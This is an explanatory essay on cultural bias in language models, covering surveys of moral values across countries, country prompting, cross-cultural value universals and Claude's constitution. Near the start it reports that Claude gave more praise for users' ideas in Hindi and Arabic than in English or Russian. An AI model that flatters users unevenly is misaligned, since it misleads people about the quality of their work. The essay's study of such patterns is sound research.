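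When people asked about romantic relationships, Claude brought up "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" disproportionately often. Healthy boundaries fit the ethic of autonomy more naturally than the ethic of community, so this pattern in real use gives the audit some support. The support is limited because Anthropic didn't compare users from different countries. A Claude model also did the classifying, and Anthropic notes that it may have been biased toward finding values like its own.

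Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, covered 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. After controlling for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, the researchers found that Claude's responses showed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. Warmth included praise for the user's ideas, and rigor included correcting details and asking for evidence. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could therefore get different impressions of how good it is. None of the study's dimensions measures individualism, so the results don't show whether Claude sides with users or their families when they disagree. Anthropic doesn't yet know what causes the differences between languages or which of them users would want.

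### Estimates of moral values in 48 countries

A model that adjusts its advice to a user's country needs accurate estimates of what people there value. Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari tested such estimates in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). They asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people. According to Dolan's *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* (2026), the researchers repeated each question ten times with several versions of GPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models.

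The models overestimated people's overall moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to rate care too high and purity too low. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

The errors on care and purity could come from projecting secular Western values onto everyone. The errors in overall concern are harder to explain that way, because the models also got Western countries wrong, overestimating their concern. Dolan compares this to the common human bias of overrating good qualities in groups like one's own and underrating them in others.

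Zewail and colleagues also surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated moral concern outside the West. A second questionnaire, based on the theory that morality consists of ways to cooperate, gave a similar result.

The main survey took place online, so its participants may be more educated and globally connected than most people in their countries. That probably makes them more like Westerners, so it doesn't obviously explain the models' errors. Differences in how people use rating scales could partly explain them. In some countries people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, and a model that didn't account for this would seem to underestimate their moral concern.

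Newer models may match people's moral judgments better. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the judgments of many older or smaller models correlated negatively or not at all with people's, while those of advanced models had much higher positive correlations. The match was still best for WEIRD countries.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

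Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling tested recent models on more ordinary matters in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (September 2026). They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviors, such as kissing, talking or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating.

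For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues calculated how much the average ratings varied between societies, both in the survey and in a model's estimates. The estimates varied 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages, so the models made societies too similar to one another. A general tendency to avoid extreme ratings doesn't explain this, because within a single society the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did.

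The models' estimates also only weakly predicted which societies were stricter about a given behavior. For each scenario, the correlation between estimated and real averages was calculated across societies. These correlations averaged between .23 and .33 depending on the model, or between .26 and .40 after allowing for noise in the data.

The weak correlation is arguably the more serious failing. Someone who knows little about Algeria should guess that its values are close to the world average. If a forecaster's guesses correlate at .3 with the truth, the squared errors are smallest when the guesses vary about 30% as much as the real values. By this standard, the models' estimates varied too much between societies, given how weakly they correlated with the real values.

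The models' estimates were most accurate for kissing and flirting and poor for behaviors like talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues found that accuracy was highest for behaviors that people object to as vulgar, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in these. Comparing Algeria and Saudi Arabia was an especially good test because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. Across 16 societies, using the local language modestly improved the estimates.

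When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth put the United States second. But when these ratings were compared with each society's actual survey answers, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies.

The survey used convenience samples, and students made up an average of 70% of each society's participants. The high share of students doesn't seem to explain the weak results, because students' average ratings were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised the average correlation only from .28 to .30.

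### Telling the model which country to answer for

Country prompting means telling a model which country the user is from, or asking it to answer as a person from that country would. Tao and colleagues ran the best-known early test, on five versions of GPT released between 2020 and 2024. They asked each model to answer the ten questions behind the map of values as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. With the GPT-4 models, country prompting brought the answers closer to people's real answers for 71% to 81% of places. GPT-4o's average distance from a country's true position on the map fell from 2.42 to 1.57.

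The gains were very uneven. Asking GPT-4o to answer as a Jordanian reduced the distance between its answers and Jordan's from 4.10 to 0.36. Its default answers were already very close to Finland's, and asking it to answer as a Finn increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, showed that the wording of a request greatly affects how closely a model's answers match those of local people. They asked four newer models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in the languages of 12 countries, and for Canada in French. They measured the gap between a model's answers and local people's on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a country in the prompt, the gap averaged between .31 and .37. The table gives the average reduction in the gap from each wording, with negative numbers where the gap grew.

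| Model | "I am from X" | "Answer as if you are from X" | "How do you think someone from X would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | .007 | .031 | .073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .018 | .019 | .019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .038 | .059 | .075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −.007 | .020 | .034 |

Even the best results removed only about a fifth of the gap. The gap could never fall to zero, because a model gave one answer to each question and people within a population disagree. The models mostly came closer to local opinion when asked to predict it than when a user only mentioned their country, so at least some of them contain more information about local values than their ordinary answers reflect. It is less clear whether they should use that information unprompted. An Egyptian who mentions being Egyptian hasn't asked for the average Egyptian's opinion, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how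 a model should respond.

Country prompting helped most with religion. Depending on the model, it also helped with gender roles and with how much people prioritize work and material security. It helped much less with trust in institutions and with democracy. GPT-5.4, for example, greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. Country prompting also helped little, or made estimates worse, for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, which fits the earlier result for Finland. The models seem to handle large, well-known contrasts between countries better than small ones.

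Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three models, built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi, and none predicted local answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini did.

Models' answers also vary less than real people's, even when the prompt names a country. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, a model produced 2,000 simulated respondents for each type of prompt, and many shared the same points on the value map. The average answers fell short of the target country's position.

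The same researchers got better results by describing individual people instead of naming a country. They turned each real respondent's answers to the map's questions into a short description of that person's values, then asked the model to answer other survey questions as that person. Averaging the model's answers over many such people gave more accurate national averages, especially for countries that models usually get wrong, such as Ghana. The answers still varied too little, so the researchers adjusted the probabilities of the answer options, which brought the spread much closer to that of real populations without changing the average. The method requires survey answers from the country, so it can't replace a survey where nobody has conducted one.

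## Evidence for values shared across cultures

A language model that leans toward WEIRD values misrepresents other people only where their values differ from WEIRD ones. If nearly all cultures share some values, a model could express them without imposing one culture's outlook on another. But calling a value "universal" can mean at least three things.

Some people who call a value universal may mean that every culture regards it as good. Anthropologists' descriptions of many societies can test this, and a society that condemned the value would be a counterexample. Others may mean that cultures also agree on which values matter most, which researchers can test only by asking people in many countries to rate the same list. Still others may mean that the value applies to everyone, including people who reject it. No survey can settle that claim. Many societies accepted slavery for centuries,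 and few people now think that their agreement made it right.

### Cooperation in 60 societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's outcome depends on what others do, to identify seven cooperative behaviors that every culture should consider good if the theory is right.

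They looked for these behaviors in the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' detailed accounts of particular societies. Their sample covered 60 societies from six world regions, each with at least 1,200 pages of material and a trained ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. Searches for passages about ethics, norms and related subjects produced 3,460 paragraphs. Two of the researchers read them all and judged whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviors as morally good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant, and the three resolved their disagreements through discussion.

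The final count was 962 moral judgments, of which 961 were positive.

| Behavior | Positive | Negative | Societies with a positive judgment (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 |
| Helping family | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Returning favors and avenging injuries | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
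| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 17 | 0 | 9 |

The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance. But seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described respect for property as good.

The evidence that no society condemns these behaviors is much stronger than the evidence that every society praises all of them. Curry and colleagues attribute many of the missing values to thin records, because societies with more paragraphs in the archive also showed more of the seven values. They also defined fair division strictly, excluding general praise for sharing. Later automated coding of the wider archive also found most of the seven values in most societies.

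The coding rules made positive results fairly easy to get, since a mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough to count as moral approval. The categories are also so broad that opposing views could count as support for the same value. Nearly every society approved of respecting property, but societies differed in who could own what, including whether people could own each other.

The psychologist Paul Bloom objected in a published comment that morality covers more than cooperation, because people everywhere also have moral views about matters such as sex and the treatment of the dead. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also objects that the theory neglects disgust and the value of purity. Curry and colleagues answered that much sexual morality may turn out to be about cooperation, since infidelity breaks an agreement and eloping defies parents,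 but they haven't tested this yet. If they are wrong, a shared core built only from their seven values would omit most of what Shweder called the ethic of divinity, and models already tend to underestimate how much people care about purity.

The philosopher David Wong argued that cultures can agree that two duties are good and still disagree about what to do when they conflict. This problem matters more for advice. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian philosopher, held that a son should follow what is right rather than follow his father.

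Curry and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how strongly societies held each value or how they resolved conflicts between values. Their impression was that some societies put family before the group, while others did the reverse. An eldest child who must choose between aging parents and a job abroad probably already agrees that helping family is good, but a list of shared values doesn't help them decide how much that should count against the job.

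### How people in different countries rank values

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, looked for agreement across cultures in how people rank values. People rated individual values, such as honesty or wealth, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance), and the researchers combined these ratings into scores for ten types of values. The study covered 63 nations, with representative or nearly representative samples from 13, schoolteachers from 56 and college students from 54.

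Benevolence, which includes helpfulness, honesty and loyalty, had the highest average rating in all three sets. Self-direction (independent thought and choosing one's own goals) and universalism (which includes equality and social justice) came next. Power, which includes wealth, was always last, with tradition and stimulation just above it. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism were in the middle.

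To see how widely people shared this order, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ratings of the ten values with the average of the other nations. The correlations averaged .92 for the 13 national samples, .90 for teachers and .91 for students. The high position of self-direction fits poorly with any simple contrast between an individualist West and a collectivist rest of the world. They suggest that the common order reflects what any group needs to survive: cooperation among people who live closely together, productive work, and some room for personal desires.

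Groups whose ratings correlate this highly can still differ in their values. The average ratings of teachers and students correlated at .93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten value types, with teachers caring more about tradition and students more about pleasure. A correlation of .9 between two countries therefore doesn't mean their people would give the same advice.

The main exception was Africa, where the average correlation fell to .80 for teachers and .73 for students. In every black African sample, people rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. In some of these samples, including those from Uganda and Nigeria, people's answers didn't clearly separate the ten value types, so unreliable data may explain part of the gap. But all the African samples showed the same alternative order of values,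 and Schwartz and Bardi treat it as real.

The choice of samples probably makes the agreement look wider than it is. The only African group among the 13 national samples was employed white South Africans, who had the highest correlation, at .97. None of the 13 came from South Asia or a Muslim-majority country. The teacher and student samples cover many more places, but teachers and students have more schooling than most people around them. These gaps are a milder version of the sampling problem that Henrich and colleagues described in psychology.

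In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) asked how much people within a country share values that set them apart from people elsewhere. One way to measure this is the intraclass correlation, the proportion of the total variation in people's ratings of a value that comes from differences between countries. If the ratings have a total variance of 10, and differences between national averages account for 1 of it, the intraclass correlation is .10, and you can predict little about how someone rates the value from their country.

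Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement about values across countries, and concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are wrong. They used three datasets, each with a different measure of values: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries. Values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence were important almost everywhere. Only conformity values seemed likely to be shared within a culture and to distinguish it from others. They also ruled out two other explanations for these results: differences in how people use rating scales, and people's tendency to judge themselves against those around them.

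These findings are compatible with the evidence that models lean toward WEIRD countries. Schwartz's ratings concern abstract values, while the widest gaps between models and people outside the West are often on particular subjects such as homosexuality and divorce. Two people can both rank equality among their highest values and disagree about whether it requires recognizing a same-sex marriage. But the findings are evidence against treating a country as if it had one opinion. A model that answers every Nigerian with the average Nigerian view would misjudge many of them, even if it estimated the average perfectly.

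### Whom a self-driving car should spare

The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues, including Henrich, published in *Nature* in 2018, found both broad agreement and regional differences. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car that was about to kill one of two groups, and chose which group to spare. The groups differed in features such as their size, the characters' age and sex, and whether the characters were human. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

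They measured each preference as a difference in probability. For example, if people spared the younger characters in 70% of the relevant choices and the older ones in 30%, the preference for the young would be 40 percentage points. Worldwide, the three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

The strength of these preferences varied between three broad clusters of countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster, which included many East Asian and Muslim-majority countries. In a Southern cluster, mostly Latin American countries and places with French influence, the preference for humans over pets was weaker and the preference for women over men was stronger. A car programmed to follow the world average would therefore favor the young more than people in the Eastern cluster want, even though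 people in most countries favor the young to some degree.

The participants were volunteers with internet access, and many were young, educated men, so the study is better evidence about differences among such people than about whole populations. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that other researchers later gave similar dilemmas to five language models in several languages. The models' preferences differed from people's and changed with the language.

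### Human rights and less WEIRD models

The best-known claim that some values are valid for everyone is that all people have human rights. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and governments in Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa later agreed on regional charters. These documents show that governments from many cultures have recognized similar principles, but not that most people in those countries agree or that the principles are valid. In 1947, while the UN was preparing the Declaration, the board of the American Anthropological Association warned that what is considered a human right in one society may be seen as antisocial in another.

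Zhou and colleagues asked whether a less WEIRD model would conflict more with these rights. They gave World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM (a model trained on text in 46 languages) and Qwen. They then used three models to check whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration or the regional charters, and counted an answer as a violation if at least two of the three flagged it.

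The second column below shows how much more closely each model's answers matched those of Western countries than those of other countries, on a scale from −1 to 1. The remaining columns show the percentage of each model's answers that violated each document.

| Model | Match with Western countries | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
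| GPT-4 | .25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | .23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | .14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | .11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues report in their abstract that less WEIRD models such as BLOOM and Qwen were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. This is true only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, which they identify as the WEIRDest of the five models, was level with Qwen under the Universal Declaration and did worse than both Qwen and BLOOM under the Southeast Asian charter. Llama-3, which matched Western countries almost as closely as GPT-4 did, had the most violations under the Arab and African charters. GPT-4 did best, possibly because of its alignment training or general ability. With only five models, the results don't show that being more WEIRD reduces violations.

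The judging adds more doubt. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM were the three judges, so they were partly grading their own answers. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 150 answers, consulting an expert where they disagreed, and found that the judges were right 91% of the time. But only about one answer in seven was a violation, so a judge who never found any violations would have been right about 86% of the time. The judges also counted some descriptions of abuses as violations. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates were "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, which was counted as a violation of political rights even though reporting an abuse doesn't mean endorsing it.

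The models are old, too. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM date from 2022, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

Survey answers from real people are better evidence for the tension that Zhou and colleagues describe. In New Zealand, 91% of respondents said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A model that matched Tajik opinion on this question would represent Tajikistan more accurately, but it would also be more likely to excuse violence against women there.

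### Is a lean toward WEIRD values a fault?

Some critics argue that language models' lean toward WEIRD values misrepresents billions of people and presents local values as human ones. Atari and colleagues made this criticism of researchers who compare models with "humans" in general. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, worries that advice from one tradition could gradually change how people elsewhere think about contested moral questions.

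Others hold that some values common in WEIRD societies are worth keeping even where majorities reject them. Equal rights for women are the clearest case. This defense doesn't require that the West thought of these values first or that Western majorities always agreed with them. Swiss men voted against giving women the vote in 1959 and accepted it only in 1971. Such values also exist outside WEIRD societies. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Costa Rica's strong protection of human rights. Because people within a country disagree, a model whose answers follow the majority view may work against the people whose rights are in question.

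Both sides have a point, but they often have different questions in mind. A model asked what most people in Tajikistan think about wife-beating should report it accurately, however bad the opinion is. But if a Tajik woman asks whether her husband is entitled to hit her, majority opinion in her country is no reason for the model to say yes.

Human rights also justify less of the models' individualist lean than they may seem to. They support a woman's right to choose between her career and her family's wishes, but they don't imply that she should choose the career. Someone can fully accept equal rights and still give great weight to the duties of a daughter or an eldest son. A model could therefore make much of its advice less individualist without changing its position on human rights. The difficult cases are those where people disagree about whether a right is at stake, as with abortion.

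### Universal principles in Claude's constitution

A developer can try to avoid choosing between cultures by using principles that most governments have accepted. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a written set of principles that the model uses to evaluate and revise its answers. Some of these principles came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. As Pourdavood argues, the principles may aim to be universal, but a particular group of people still selected, interpreted and weighted them.

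Selection matters because the Declaration includes protection of the family and duties to the community as well as individual freedoms. Interpretation matters because even a principle that everyone accepts can leave a question open. Two of the principles Pourdavood examined are to choose the least discriminatory response and to choose the one most respectful of freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Suppose a father writes that his son is gay and that the family's religion condemns this. Whether the condemnation is discrimination, protected belief or both depends on how someone applies the two principles.

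Asking the public to help write a constitution doesn't remove this problem if everyone asked comes from one country. In one experiment, a model trained on principles that about 1,000 people contributed through an online platform showed less bias on several measures than one trained on a constitution written by researchers, but all the contributors were American.

Pourdavood put 55 questions from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet 4 to find out which culture its answers resemble. They correlated most strongly with those of Germany (.86), the Netherlands (.85) and New Zealand (.84). The United States came 14th, at .77, and Libya was last, at .28. Pourdavood also turned each question into a request for advice and added a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Nigeria". Naming any of 12 countries slightly changed the tone of the advice but not the values behind it. The audit of ten personal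 dilemmas, however, found a modest adjustment for Nigerian users.

On most of the questions, Claude's answers were more extreme than the average in any country. Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds, but the comparison is between national averages and something close to a single respondent. Claude gave the same answer all five times to 40 of the 47 questions with several usable answers. A person who rates homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability will also be more extreme than every country's average, since every country includes people who disagree.

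Pourdavood chose questions on which countries differ most, because questions that everyone answers alike can't be used to place a model among cultures. The results therefore can't show how much of the shared core Claude also expresses. They also don't show that the constitution caused the lean, since models from companies with different training methods lean in a similar direction. Testing that would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the constitution and one without, and comparing their answers.
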